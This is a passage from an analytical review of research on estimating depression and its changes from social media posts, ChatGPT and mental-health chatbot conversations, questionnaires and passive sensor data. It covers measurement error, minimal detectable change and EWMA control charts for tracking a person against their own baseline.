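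The difference is in the expected direction, but small. Each figure varied by about 0.017 between test groups, and even the earlier half did well, although for many users it ended months before the event. A model that used only the ten most recent posts scored 0.677, while one that used the full history scored 0.763. The models therefore probably detected mostly lasting differences between people, such as what they like to discuss, and at most a modest shift toward the end.

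Even the modest shift is open to doubt. The later half ran up to June 2026 for users who never posted in a mental health forum, but ended at the first such post for those who did, which could be years earlier. The models may therefore have learned partly from when the posts were written. Names of image file formats were among the terms most typical of users who never posted in such a forum, and these seem unlikely to have much to do with mood.

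Posting frequency and the number of forums used, with an index of 0.797, identified future support seekers better than wording did. Someone who posts a lot in many places also has more chances to end up in a mental health forum, so high activity is not necessarily a sign of illness. Among people who did eventually post in one, wording gave some indication of how soon they would do so (0.698), but activity did not. Users who later sought support posted at nearly the same hours as the rest, unlike in the ChatGPT histories, where night-time use differed. But the researchers recorded hours in universal time, which mixes up the local nights of users in different countries.

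Evidence from other sites on how activity relates to depression is also contradictory. *Understanding Depressive Symptoms and Psychosocial Stressors on Twitter* describes a study in which people became less socially active before the onset of depression. According to *Predicting Depression From Language-Based Emotion Dynamics*, depressed people post more often than others, and an increase in posting may signal a change in severity. An assistant could not tell from these results whether to worry about a user who writes more or one who writes less.

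### Word counts and language models

LIWC's main weakness is that it ignores context. It counts "happy" as a positive word even in "I haven't been happy in weeks". A language model processes the whole sentence, and a study at Yale showed that this can make a difference.

In *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* (Hur, Heffner and colleagues, 2024), 467 people in two samples wrote answers to nine neutral questions based on the PHQ-9. They also filled in the PHQ-9 itself, and again three weeks later. Human raters, LIWC and ChatGPT each scored how positive or negative the written answers were. ChatGPT's scores, from the now outdated GPT-3.5, correlated almost perfectly with the human raters' scores (0.96), while LIWC's correlated less closely (0.71 to 0.75).

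All three scores tracked current depression. The human and ChatGPT ratings also predicted later depression in both samples after the researchers accounted for initial depression, but LIWC's scores did not. People whose writing was rated more negative by humans or ChatGPT tended to get worse.

The effect was small. A person's first PHQ-9 score correlated at about 0.8 with the second, which left little to predict. The changes predicted by the model with human ratings correlated with the actual changes at 0.43 in the first sample and only 0.17 in the second. Each person also wrote only once, about topics such as sleep, appetite and concentration. The study shows that tone can help predict who will get worse, but not that a person's everyday messages become more negative beforehand.

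Stallman and Haeffel, in *A paper-and-pencil questionnaire outperforms GPT for measuring cognitive vulnerability to depression*, were less successful. They used data from 930 students who had each explained in writing why 12 imagined misfortunes, such as failing an exam, might have happened to them. They wrote 30 prompts asking GPT models to estimate the students' risk of future depression from these explanations or, in a few cases, from their questionnaire scores. Estimates from four of the prompts predicted later symptoms after accounting for the students' initial symptoms, and two still did when the prompts were run again. Chance alone would produce about one or two successes in 30 attempts at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

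The students had also rated, on a standard paper questionnaire, how lasting and far-reaching they thought each cause was. Those ratings predicted later symptoms too. In a separate sample, the questionnaire again predicted later symptoms, but neither of the surviving prompts did.

The title nevertheless overstates the questionnaire's lead. In the main sample, the questionnaire explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in later symptoms, about the same as the two best prompts. The separate sample seems to have had fewer than 100 people, so a weak but real effect could easily have gone undetected. One of the two prompts had nearly as large an effect there as in the main sample, but the estimate was much more uncertain.

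A more lasting problem is that the same words can express different beliefs. Two students gave nearly identical explanations, such as not working hard enough and not being outgoing enough. On the questionnaire, which runs from 1 to 7, one scored 5.04 and the other 2.46. The first presumably regarded these as permanent failings and the second as things that could change. Even a better model could not recover that difference from the text if the students had not expressed it. But an assistant, unlike a program that only analyzes finished texts, could ask them what they meant.

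Word counts do not seem to add much to what newer models already extract from speech and text. Yeh and colleagues added LIWC scores to the representations these models produce, using five collections of English and Chinese recordings. The classifiers' F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.002 in one setup and fell by 0.008 in another. With only five collections, their statistical test could not have reached the usual significance threshold even if LIWC had helped every time, but a gain of 0.002 would hardly matter anyway. Word counts are still useful for explaining a result, because anyone can check which words produced them.

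The source of the text may matter more than the method. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, a meta-analysis of 50 studies, found an average AUC of 0.79, with the highest accuracy for structured clinical interviews. Of the possible explanations it tested one at a time for the differences between studies, only the source of the text was significant. Sehgal and colleagues' AUC of 0.591 from ChatGPT histories, where people mostly write about other things, fits that pattern.

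### Differences between groups and languages

These averages can hide groups for whom the markers fail. Rai and colleagues studied 868 Americans, half Black and half White, matched by age and gender. Each participant filled in the PHQ-9 and shared their Facebook posts. The researchers trained one model on each group's posts and tested both models on both groups. The table gives the correlation between estimated and actual depression scores.

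| Training data | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A model trained on White participants' posts accounted for about 15% of the variation in depression scores among White participants but less than 2% among Black participants. Training on posts by Black participants made no difference. Black participants used "I" more often overall than White participants did, and their use of it varied about as much from person to person, but it was unrelated to how depressed they were.

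Rai and colleagues consider it possible that depression does not show in the language of Black people, or that it shows in features they did not measure, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, objects that Facebook is a public place. He argues that people who expect prejudice have good reason to keep their distress out of their posts and may express it in private. If he is right, the gap could be smaller in conversations with an assistant. That is plausible, but a company should not assume it before someone tests it on private conversations.

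A marker can also fail because of the language a person uses. In Turkish, the verb ending usually shows who is speaking, so people often leave out the word for "I". *Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents*, a study of Turkish teenagers, found no relation between "I" words and depression. Chinese speakers often omit the subject too, which may be one reason "I" words did not track depression among the counseling clients.

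A personal baseline would solve part of this problem, because it would account for users who say "I" more often than others or write in a language that rarely needs the word. But if a person's wording stays the same as their depression deepens, a system that relied on these markers would not detect the decline, even with a baseline.

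## Estimating depression severity from conversations with an assistant

Two studies from 2026 estimated depression from conversations that people had already had with an AI. The AUC was only 0.591 for ordinary ChatGPT histories but 0.88 for conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Both studies compared each person's conversations with a single questionnaire score, so neither shows whether an assistant could follow a user's depression for months without asking about it.

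### ChatGPT histories

Sehgal and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, Britain and Canada through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Half of the participants had used ChatGPT in at least 13 different months, and together they donated 187,093 conversations. The table compares people who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8 with the rest, and d is again the size of each difference in standard deviations.

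| Measure | PHQ-8 below 10 | PHQ-8 of 10 or more | d, full history | d, last 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations begun between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Conversations seeking support | 5.3% | 11.3% | 0.46 | not reported |
| Problems with other people | 2.2% | 4.4% | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Sustained self-blame or hopelessness | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
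| "I", "me", "my" per 1,000 words | 25.3 | 30.8 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Absolutist words per 1,000 words | 3.7 | 4.3 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

The researchers looked for support-seeking only in conversations about health or mental health and in an equal number of random others, so the support figures are not shares of all conversations. People with more symptoms sought support in 1.6% of the random conversations and the rest in 0.6%, so someone who uses ChatGPT mainly for spreadsheets would rarely show this sign. GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, assigned the labels for support-seeking, loneliness and the other subjects, and nobody validated them. The hours and word counts do not depend on those labels.

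The familiar word markers differed in the expected direction, but only slightly. People with more symptoms used about one extra "I", "me" or "my" in every 180 words and one extra absolutist word in every 1,500. The word most closely associated with more symptoms was "her", while words about work were more common among people with fewer symptoms. People with more symptoms may write more about relationships. Gender may also contribute to the difference, since women made up 58% of the group with more symptoms and 43% of the other.

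The AUC of 0.591 came from a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up weighted word frequencies. It used the LIWC categories of the users' own messages and ignored the hours and subject labels, which probably reduced its accuracy. If the shares of support-seeking conversations followed bell curves, that measure alone would reach an AUC of about 0.63. This figure is rough because the shares are very uneven, but a model that combined subjects, hours and wording might well do better than 0.591.

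ChatGPT did not clearly refer people with worse symptoms to professionals more often. In conversations about health or mental health, it recommended a professional 16.9% of the time to people with more symptoms and 16.0% of the time to the others. After adjustment for topic, model version and other differences, the gap was 2.5 percentage points, with a plausible range from zero to about five. A modest increase in referrals is possible, but the rate of support-seeking had doubled. Many of these conversations were with older versions of ChatGPT, and current ones may behave differently.

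### First-week conversations with Ash

Ash is a product of Slingshot AI, a New York company. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, describe it as a general language model further trained on more than 900,000 hours of transcripts related to mental health. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* covers 3,953 Ash users who filled in the PHQ-9 before their first conversation and exchanged at least ten messages in their first week.

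The researchers started from Qwen 3.5 27B, an open language model with 27 billion parameters. They replaced its last step, which normally outputs the next word, with a regression head, a small component that outputs an estimated PHQ-9 score. The input was up to 300 messages from the user's first week, including Ash's replies. They trained the model to bring its estimates closer to the scores users had reported.

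Only 3,111 users with questionnaire scores were available for training, and few of them had low scores. The researchers therefore added 2,413 users with estimated scores. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate scores from transcripts and kept 521 users with estimates below 10. They used partly trained versions of their own model to estimate scores for the other 1,892 users, who covered all levels of severity.

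These additions reduced the average error only slightly, from 4.07 to 3.96 points. They helped more at the ends of the scale. When the five severity bands counted equally, the error fell from 4.67 to 4.26 points. The final system averaged the estimates of two models with different training.

For 422 users the researchers had kept out of training, the final system's estimates differed from the reported scores by an average of 3.98 points (the mean absolute error). Guessing the sample's average score for everyone would have given an error of roughly five points, so using the conversations reduced the error by about one point. The correlation between estimated and reported scores was 0.67.

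At the usual cutoff of 10, sensitivity was 0.92 and specificity 0.64. About 91% of the people flagged scored 10 or more, but so did 80% of the whole group, and precision would be much lower in the general population.

The system underestimated most of the people with severe symptoms, the group for whom accuracy matters most. Of these 127 people, it placed 51 in the severe band (a recall of 0.40), 56 one band too low, and 20 lower still. It also correctly identified only one of the 29 people with minimal symptoms.

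Slingshot AI paid for the study, and all seven authors are employees who hold equity in the company. They acknowledge its commercial interest in monitoring symptoms this way. They also report the poor recall for severe cases, so there is no particular reason to distrust the numbers. But the transcripts and code are private, so nobody outside the company can rerun the analysis.

Because the input included Ash's replies, the model could in principle have relied on them to predict the score. Many models trained on a well-known collection of interviews were accurate because they used the interviewer's scripted questions in this way. Hull and colleagues state that Ash had no access to symptom scores in their own trial. If that was also true here, its replies could reflect a user's depression only through what the user had written, which would be a legitimate source.

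### Why the results differ

The main reason is probably that people open Ash to talk about how they feel, whereas only 3.5% of the ChatGPT conversations were about mental health. Facebook posts and text messages are also mostly about other things, and in earlier work that the Ash study cites, models' estimates correlated with PHQ scores at only 0.36 for posts and 0.29 for messages.

The populations also differ, but this explains less of the gap than it might seem to. Ash users averaged 16 points on the PHQ-9, and 61% reported at least some thoughts of death or self-harm. The ChatGPT users averaged 6.4 on the PHQ-8. But the AUC does not depend on how common depression is in a sample, and the average questionnaire scores of cases and non-cases differed by similar amounts in both studies, 10 points in the ChatGPT sample and about 12 in the Ash sample, judging by the midpoints of the severity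 bands. If both populations had written about the same things, telling cases from non-cases should have been almost equally easy in the two samples.

It is hard to say how much the method contributed. The Ash model could use context that word counts ignore, but the Ash researchers did not report how well word counts would have done on their transcripts, and Sehgal and colleagues did not fine-tune a language model on theirs. The figure of 0.591 is therefore not an upper limit for general conversations, and a stronger model might do much better.

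The last difference is timing. Ash users filled in the questionnaire just before the week of conversations that the model used. The PHQ-8 covers the previous two weeks, but the ChatGPT histories went back a year or more, so most of the text came from before the period the score covered. Someone who had recovered from depression by the time of the survey would count as a non-case, even if their history contained months of depressed writing.

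Sehgal and colleagues checked this by repeating their group comparisons with recent conversations only. The differences did not become clearer, as the last column of the table shows. In the last 14 days, the differences in pronouns and absolutist words were no longer statistically significant, partly because the typical participant had only seven conversations in that period, compared with about 105 in the full history. The share of conversations with self-blame or hopelessness rose to 3.4% among people with more symptoms, but it varied so much between people that d still fell. The comparison does not show whether better timing would help if there were enough text, and the researchers did not repeat the prediction itself with recent conversations only.

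### The questionnaire's own errors

Both studies treat the questionnaire score as the truth, although people's answers are imprecise. *Charting the course of depression care* (Ajele and Idemudia, 2025) pooled eight studies in which 1,208 people took the PHQ-9 twice. The two scores correlated at 0.82. Some of the disagreement may be real change between the two dates, but much of it is probably noise.

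Noise in the questionnaire limits how accurate any estimate can appear. If 82% of the variation in scores is real, even perfect estimates of each person's true severity would correlate with the questionnaire scores at only 0.91, the square root of 0.82. In a sample whose scores vary as much as the Ash users' did, those estimates would miss the reported score by about two points on average. This noise can therefore explain part of the model's four-point error, but not most of it.

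Some of the noise comes from the wording of the PHQ, which asks how often a problem has "bothered" someone. In *Interpretation Issues With the Patient Health Questionnaire Instructions*, Panayiotou, Razum and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine that they overslept nearly every day and did not mind. According to the instructions, they should answer "not at all", because the oversleeping did not bother them. Only 54.7% of a general sample and 15.5% of a sample with at least moderate depression chose that answer. Most of the depressed participants gave the maximum score instead. A trial with 200 adults, described in epocrates' *A single emphasized word changed PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores* (2026), suggests that changing the emphasis in the instructions can move people across severity thresholds.

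Careless answers are another source of error. In the Ash study, Claude Opus 4.8 compared 750 transcripts with the users' questionnaire answers and judged that 10.1% of the transcripts contradicted the score. Among users with minimal scores, the share was 33.3%, and a quarter of these users had answered zero to every question. Some of them may have clicked through the form to reach the chatbot. If so, inaccurate answers partly explain the model's failure to recognize minimal cases. However, no clinician seems to have checked Claude's judgments.

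Errors that repeat distort a measurement of change much less than errors that vary. If a woman always counts harmless oversleeping as a symptom, it adds the same points to her scores in March and June, and those points cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Errors from careless answers vary from one score to the next, so they do not cancel in this way.

### From one estimate to a change

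Clinicians commonly regard five points as the smallest meaningful change on the PHQ-9, but even the questionnaire cannot reliably detect a change that small in one person. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal detectable change of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, used data from 42,548 people to calculate how far apart two scores must be for 95% confidence that the difference is more than measurement error. They found a threshold of 5.7 points for the PHQ-9 and 5.5 for the PHQ-8, and they suggest about seven where half of the patients have major depression. England's public talking-therapy service uses a threshold of six.

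Their formula multiplies the standard deviation of a single score's error by √2, because a difference contains two errors, and then by 1.96, the usual factor for 95% confidence. The same steps work for the Ash model:

1. If errors follow a bell curve around zero, their standard deviation is 1.25 times the mean absolute error. An average error of 3.98 points thus means a standard deviation of 5.0.
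2. If the errors of two estimates are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is 5.0 × √2, or 7.1.
3. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 13.8 points, about half of the whole scale.

On these assumptions, a person whose depression had not changed would appear to worsen by five points or more 24% of the time, while a person who had actually worsened by five points would appear to do so only half of the time.

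The calculation somewhat overstates the model's error because it includes the questionnaire's noise. Removing that noise, using the reliability of 0.82, lowers the threshold from 13.8 to about 12 points, which is still twice the questionnaire's own threshold.

It could help much more if the model's errors about each person are stable. If a man writes so dramatically that the model always places him four points too high, the error disappears from the difference between two of his estimates. The benefit depends on the correlation between a person's errors at two times, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical.

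| Correlation between the two errors | Standard deviation of the difference | Change needed for 95% confidence | Unchanged people who appear to worsen by five points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 13.8 | 24% |
| 0.3 | 5.9 | 11.6 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 6% |

At a correlation of 0.8, the model would detect change nearly as well as the questionnaire. Nobody can tell which row applies, because the study has only one score per person.

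Estimates that lie too close to the average have the opposite effect. The Ash model's estimates were off by an average of 6.4 points for people with minimal symptoms, almost always too high, and by 5.0 points for people with severe symptoms, mostly too low. If changes within a person follow the same pattern as differences between people, a 21-point rise on the questionnaire, from 2 to 23, would appear as a rise of only about 10 points in the estimates. Stretching the estimates to restore the full range would enlarge the random errors by the same factor.

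This compression can also make errors look reassuringly stable. A model that always gave everyone 16 points would make the same error each time for anyone whose depression stayed equally severe, but it would never detect a change.

The Ash study is inconsistent about whether its model can track changes within a user. It says in one passage that the model can support this, but elsewhere acknowledges that a meaningful change is close in size to the model's average error, and that the model needs testing against such changes before anyone uses it for alerts. The second statement is better supported.

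### A test with simulated clients

Li, He and Wu (2026), in *LongCounsel-8*, tested whether methods that score depression well in single conversations can also track how it changes across several. Real counseling transcripts with a depression score for every session are rarely public, so the researchers had language models play both counselor and client. Each simulated client went through five sessions, and a PHQ-8 score set in advance for each session determined which symptoms the client showed. This produced 7,749 series in which the true change was known.

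In the main dataset, the most accurate method missed the score of a single session by 2.59 points on average, less than the Ash model did. Its error for the change between neighboring sessions was larger, at 3.06 points. Assuming that nobody's score changed gave an error of 2.48 points, and none of the five methods did better.

If the best method's errors had been independent, its error in estimating change would have been about 3.7 points. The actual error was 3.06, which suggests that neighboring errors had a correlation of roughly 0.3 and partly canceled. The correlation could be higher for real people, because their writing habits probably differ more than those of clients generated by one language model.

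"No change" is a hard baseline to beat because most changes between sessions were small, but it can never detect a change. For true changes of at least five points, methods that used one session at a time got the direction right in 72% to 84% of cases. However, they detected at most a third of the occasions when a client crossed the cutoff of 10, and at most 40% in a second dataset, so a warning system that relied on crossings would have missed most of them.

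Including earlier sessions mainly made the methods less responsive to change. One method has a language model fill in the questionnaire from the transcript. When it used one session at a time, it estimated large improvements of about seven points as 3.4 points. When it also received the earlier sessions, that estimate shrank to 1.2 points. For large worsening, the estimate shrank from 3.1 points to 1.7. Symptoms from old sessions apparently kept its severity estimates high after the client had recovered.

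*EmoTrack* (2026) reports a similar effect. Giving a model a memory of the previous session reduced its error by 6% to 9% when severity had stayed the same, but increased it by 2% to 3% when severity had shifted by five points or more. An assistant that remembers its users could therefore give steadier estimates but be slower to detect that someone is getting worse.

All these clients showed symptoms because a script told them to, whereas real people may hide theirs or talk about something else. A test with real users would need repeated questionnaires alongside the conversations, and Slingshot AI has collected some. Hull and colleagues followed 299 Ash users with at least moderate depression or anxiety, who could fill in the PHQ-9 at the start and up to six more times over a year. Of the 217 people with PHQ-9 scores at week six, only 5 had deteriorated on that measure. At that rate, a study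 would need about 4,300 participants to observe 100 people getting worse.

Such a study would also have less text to work with over time. The typical participant sent about 51 messages a week during the first six weeks, 1.5 a week from then until the sixth month, and none in a typical week after that. The Ash model used a median of 80 messages from a single week for each estimate. The therapy patients whom Brindle and colleagues studied would be a more promising group because far more of them deteriorated, although they were writing to human therapists.

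## Measuring change against a person's own baseline

A control chart tracks a running average of a person's depression scores and signals when that average leaves limits calculated from a stable period. It uses every score, whereas subtracting one score from another ignores those in between. Engineers developed control charts for industrial production, for instance to detect when a machine starts to underfill bottles. Since 2019, psychologists have applied one kind, the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart, to people's moods.

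### How the chart works

Smit, Schat and Ceulemans (2022), in *The Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Procedure for Detecting Changes*, describe two phases. The first is the baseline phase, which supplies the person's mean score μ and standard deviation σ. In the monitoring phase, each new score xᵢ updates the running average zᵢ:

zᵢ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)zᵢ₋₁

The average starts at the baseline mean, and λ (lambda) is the weight of the newest score. With λ = 0.2, the newest score counts for 20%, the one before it for 16%, the one before that for 12.8%, and so on. The upper and lower limits are:

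μ ± Lσ√( λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)²ⁱ] )

The square root scales the spread of single scores down to that of the running average. The term in square brackets grows toward 1, so the limits widen over the first several scores and then level off. L sets how far the average can move from the baseline before the chart signals.

A small λ averages over more scores, which helps detect small shifts but slows the reaction to large ones. Engineers usually choose a value between 0.05 and 0.25, and values from 0.05 to 0.10 worked best in simulations with daily mood averages. L then depends on how many scores should pass, on average, before a stable person sets off a false alarm. The traditional choice is 370, or about a year of daily scores. Smit and colleagues argue that this number should depend on what an alarm costs, since it costs more for a therapist to check on a patient than for a mechanic to check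 a machine. In one of their simulated series, raising the expected time to a false alarm from 100 to 1,000 scores delayed the detection of a real change by only three scores.

### A worked example

Suppose a man's PHQ-9 scores have a baseline mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3, and his score then rises by half a point a week as his depression worsens. The chart uses λ = 0.2 and L = 2.7, and for now his scores contain no noise. The table shows the chart with one conversation a week and one every four weeks.

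| Week | Score | Running average, weekly | Upper limit, weekly | Running average, four-weekly | Upper limit, four-weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.0 | 8.82 | 10.46 | 8.40 | 9.62 |
| 8 | 12.0 | 10.34 | 10.66 | 9.12 | 10.07 |
| 9 | 12.5 | **10.77** | 10.68 | – | – |
| 12 | 14.0 | – | – | 10.10 | 10.32 |
| 16 | 16.0 | – | – | **11.28** | 10.46 |

With weekly conversations, the chart signals in week 9, after a rise of 4.5 points. With one conversation every four weeks, it signals in week 16, after a rise of 8 points, by which time the man's depression is moderately severe.

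The weekly chart still detects the decline sooner than simpler rules would. A single score would not reach three standard deviations above the baseline mean until week 18. Comparing each score only with its neighbors, as some relapse detectors for schizophrenia do, might never reveal the decline.

Giving each conversation more weight does not make up for the gaps. With λ = 0.59, a four-week-old score loses as much weight in one step as it would in four weekly updates. But the average varies more, so the limits have to be wider, and the chart still signals in week 16.

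Noise can make the signal come earlier or later than week 9. If the man's weekly scores scatter around the rising trend as much as they did in the baseline, about one such person in eight would be above the limit in week 6, and one in 14 would still be below it in week 12. Noise also causes false alarms in people who have not changed, on average one every four to five years with weekly scores and these settings. Lowering L to 2 would move the noise-free signal only one week earlier, to week 8, but would increase false alarms to roughly one a year.

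These figures assume accurate scores. If the scores came from a text-based model with random errors as large as those in the Ash study, the limits would have to be almost twice as wide, and the signal would come in week 15, after a rise of 7.5 points.

The baseline also contains error. A mean of eight weekly scores is typically off by about one point, which moves both limits by the same amount. The formula also assumes that scores are independent, but someone who feels low in the morning often still feels low at noon. Smit and colleagues therefore recommend charting daily averages, which removes much of this dependence.

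### Evidence from repeated mood questionnaires

The best-known example is a man with a history of depression who rated his mood up to ten times a day for 239 days. After a 41-day baseline, his antidepressant dose was gradually reduced on a schedule he didn't know. His depression returned around day 127. In Smit and colleagues' chart of his ratings, restlessness crossed the upper limit on day 51, eleven weeks before the relapse. The rating for feeling down crossed it briefly around day 92, then fell below the lower limit around day 126, as if his mood had improved just before the relapse. It didn't stay outside the limits until after day 139.

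Restlessness might therefore give much earlier warning than low mood. But the man had started reducing his medication only nine days before the signal, and Smit and colleagues acknowledge that this alone could have made him restless.

Smit and Snippe (2023) tested the idea in a larger study, *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, which followed 41 people who had recovered from depression and were stopping their antidepressants. Participants answered short questionnaires five times a day for four months, and the first 28 days served as the baseline. Depression returned in 22 of them. Restlessness rose above the limit in 15 of the 22 and in 5 of the 19 who stayed well. In 14 of the 15, the signal came before the depression returned, and in 10 it came at least a month before.

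The chart's settings alone would produce about as many false alarms as the five that occurred. Smit and Snippe chose limits that a stable person would cross once in 318 days on average, so about a quarter of stable people should cross them within three months. At that rate, five or six of the 22 people whose depression returned would have crossed them by chance. Fifteen did, so restlessness was a warning sign, but some of those 15 signals were probably due to chance.

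Two further studies appear to have used the same 41 people. *Recurrence of depression can be foreseen by monitoring mental states* (2023) charted other feelings and thoughts. *Monitoring emotional intensity and variability to forecast depression recurrence in real time* (2024) charted the variability of people's ratings instead of their average.

| What the chart followed | Warnings among the 22 whose depression returned | False alarms among the 19 who stayed well |
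|---|---|---|
| Restlessness | 68% | 26% |
| Worry and negative thoughts about oneself | 82% | 42% |
| Stress, irritation and restlessness combined | 45% | 11% |
| Variability of emotions and negative thinking | 23–36% | 0–16% |

Tracking worry caught the most recurrences but also caused the most false alarms. Warnings based on variability were rarer and more often correct than warnings based on average levels. The two overlapped little, so using both improved detection for most emotions. An assistant that tracked only how negative a user's messages were on average would miss someone whose mood had begun to swing more widely around the same average.

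These results are encouraging, but the conditions were unusually good. Everyone was stopping an antidepressant, which is a known time of risk. Smit and Snippe paid people who completed at least 80% of the questionnaires and excluded anyone who didn't have at least a month of data at that completion rate. The typical participant in the analysis answered 88% of them. The 2023 study of worry and other mental states found that its results did not hold up with fewer observations per day. An assistant may receive only one usable conversation a week, and at that rate, matching the 140 prompts in the 28-day baseline would take more than two and a half years.

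An earlier study of bipolar disorder had much weaker results. *Control charts for monitoring mood stability as a predictor of severe episodes* applied a simpler type of chart to patients' mood scores. The charts detected about a third of manic and depressive episodes in advance, and fewer than 10% of their alarms were correct.

### Charts of movement and phone use

Charts of passive data have done worse than charts of answers to questions. Smit and colleagues also charted the physical activity of one person who wore a motion sensor while coming off antidepressants. The person's depressive symptoms increased around day 68, but their activity did not fall below the chart's lower limit until day 111.

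*Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis* (Guth, Bittendorf and colleagues, 2026) reports a more thorough test. It used 10,213 days of GPS data from 28 people with bipolar disorder, who had 26 depressive and 20 manic or hypomanic episodes in that time. Clinical interviews every two weeks established when each episode began. The researchers charted how many places people visited each day, how often they moved between places and how long they typically stayed in one.

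The researchers had decided in advance that a useful chart should have a sensitivity of at least 50% and a specificity of at least 95%. None of the three measures met both conditions, even after they adjusted λ and L to suit the data. Because of that adjustment, results in new patients would probably have been worse, so this is fairly strong evidence against using these measures alone. In earlier work on the same patients, the patients' own mood ratings detected current episodes better than phone sensors did.

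Language models can also compare two periods. In *OAK-Mind*, Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify a person's depression as improved, unchanged or worse between two periods at least 50 days apart. The model received two weeks of phone and wearable data from each period, along with the person's answers to two depression questions from the first. It described changes in sleep, activity, movement and phone use separately, combined these descriptions, and then estimated how the person would answer the same questions in the second period.

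The model was right 56% of the time in one dataset and 52% in another. Always answering "the same" would have been right 45% and 40% of the time, so the model picked up some information about change without training on similar people. But the two questions give a combined score from 0 to 6, and a one-point difference counted as improvement or worsening, so many of the changes it had to identify were probably noise. The second dataset also had only 40 test cases.

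### When the baseline is wrong

Every chart depends on a baseline recorded while the person was in their normal state. Many people may first turn to an assistant because of a problem such as a divorce or the loss of a job. If a woman usually scores 6 but scores 16 during her first two months with an assistant, her baseline will be 16. When she recovers, the chart will signal an improvement, and if she becomes ill again, it will show a return to normal.

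Guth and colleagues avoided this by postponing the baseline for patients who were ill on joining the study until interviews confirmed a stable period. They had to exclude one person who never had a long enough stable period. An assistant has no clinician to confirm that a user is well, so it would at least need to treat an early baseline as provisional and consider the level of distress as well as the change. A person who is severely depressed from the first message needs help even if the depression is not getting worse.

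The restlessness study may have had a milder version of the problem. Its baseline was measured during the final month before people were due to stop their medication completely. Restlessness later dropped below the lower limit in 11 of the 19 people who stayed well, which suggests the baseline was too high for many of them. That would make a later rise harder to detect.

Some signs have no variation to measure. If someone has never mentioned self-harm, for example, the standard deviation is zero and the formula is useless. Smit and colleagues suggest manually setting the limit at zero, so that any mention counts as a signal. An assistant should therefore never wait for a running average to change before acting on an explicit statement about suicide.

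A baseline can also become wrong later if software keeps updating it. People change jobs, habits and interests, so updating seems sensible, but it can also make a decline part of the baseline, and the chart may then fail to detect it.

*Mind Companion* (Kamber, Brogna and colleagues, 2026) describes a therapy avatar for use under a clinician's supervision that keeps a long-term record of each client's emotions. After each session, the avatar updates the record by giving the new emotional state a weight of 0.4 and the old record a weight of 0.6. This weighting does no harm there, because the record is used for continuity and a separate check looks for crises. But if an alarm compared each new score with a reference updated the same way, it could miss a gradual decline. In the worked example, where depression worsens by half a point a week, the newest score would never be more than 1.25 points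 above the reference, so the man could go from a score of 8 to 27 without an alarm.

A reference that includes a person's whole history changes more slowly, but it has a similar weakness. *BurnRiSc* (2026) looks for burnout among open-source programmers in their public activity. For each sign, it ranks the current month against all of that person's earlier months, ranks the recent trend the same way and averages the two ranks. Suppose a programmer has 12 good months, then 12 bad ones that are all equally bad. A typical bad month ranks above about three quarters of the history, and the flat trend ranks in the middle, so the average is about 0.63. *BurnRiSc* counts only values above 0.65 as elevated, so after a year of burnout the programmer would look normal again.

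It is probably safest to keep both an old, fixed baseline and a recent one. If a person differs from the old baseline but not from the recent one, they changed some time ago and have not changed back. This comparison cannot show whether the change was an illness or a new way of life.

### New habits and life events

People also change how they use an assistant, which can look like a change in their mental state. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied the donated chat histories of 300 people. Between May 2024 and mid-2025, the average person's range of topics widened considerably. The share of participants who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from about 40% to nearly 70%. Conversations on GPT-4o were 19% more likely to be about mental health and 52% less likely to be about programming than those on GPT-3.5.

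GPT-4o assigned these labels, and it agreed with human judges only 70% of the time on topics, so the exact figures are uncertain. But worsening mental health is unlikely to explain most of the change. People had a more capable model that they could talk to aloud, and they had probably grown used to it. A chart with a baseline from early 2024 would have flagged many healthy users who had only begun to discuss more of their lives.

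A company could reduce this error by subtracting the average change among similar users over the same weeks. It could also compare messages only with earlier ones of the same kind, such as requests for help with spreadsheets. Neither method would help when one person's habits change for a private reason, such as a friend's suggestion to use the assistant as a diary. A new scoring model may also give the same message a different score, so the company would have to rescore the old conversations or start a new baseline.

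Life events are harder to deal with because they change a person's actual mood. Smit and colleagues charted mood ratings from a patient with depression and several other disorders. The patient's grandmother died on day 45 of the study, and the COVID-19 lockdown began on day 74. Against a baseline that ended before the death, the ratings for feeling down rose soon after it and stayed high. Against a baseline that ran until the lockdown, and so included a month of grief, the same ratings seemed to return to normal between the two events.

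Neither chart could show whether the sadness was ordinary mourning or the start of an illness, because a chart shows only that something has changed. An assistant is better placed than a phone sensor to learn the reason, since users often mention that someone has died or that they have lost a job.

Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans (2026), in *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context*, tested two ways of accounting for events and weekends. The simpler one calculates a separate baseline for each kind of day. If a woman has an argument on a Tuesday, it compares her mood that evening with her mood on other weekdays when something bad happened. It compares her mood on a quiet Sunday with her mood on other quiet weekend days. The other method estimates how much events and weekends usually shift her mood and subtracts that amount.

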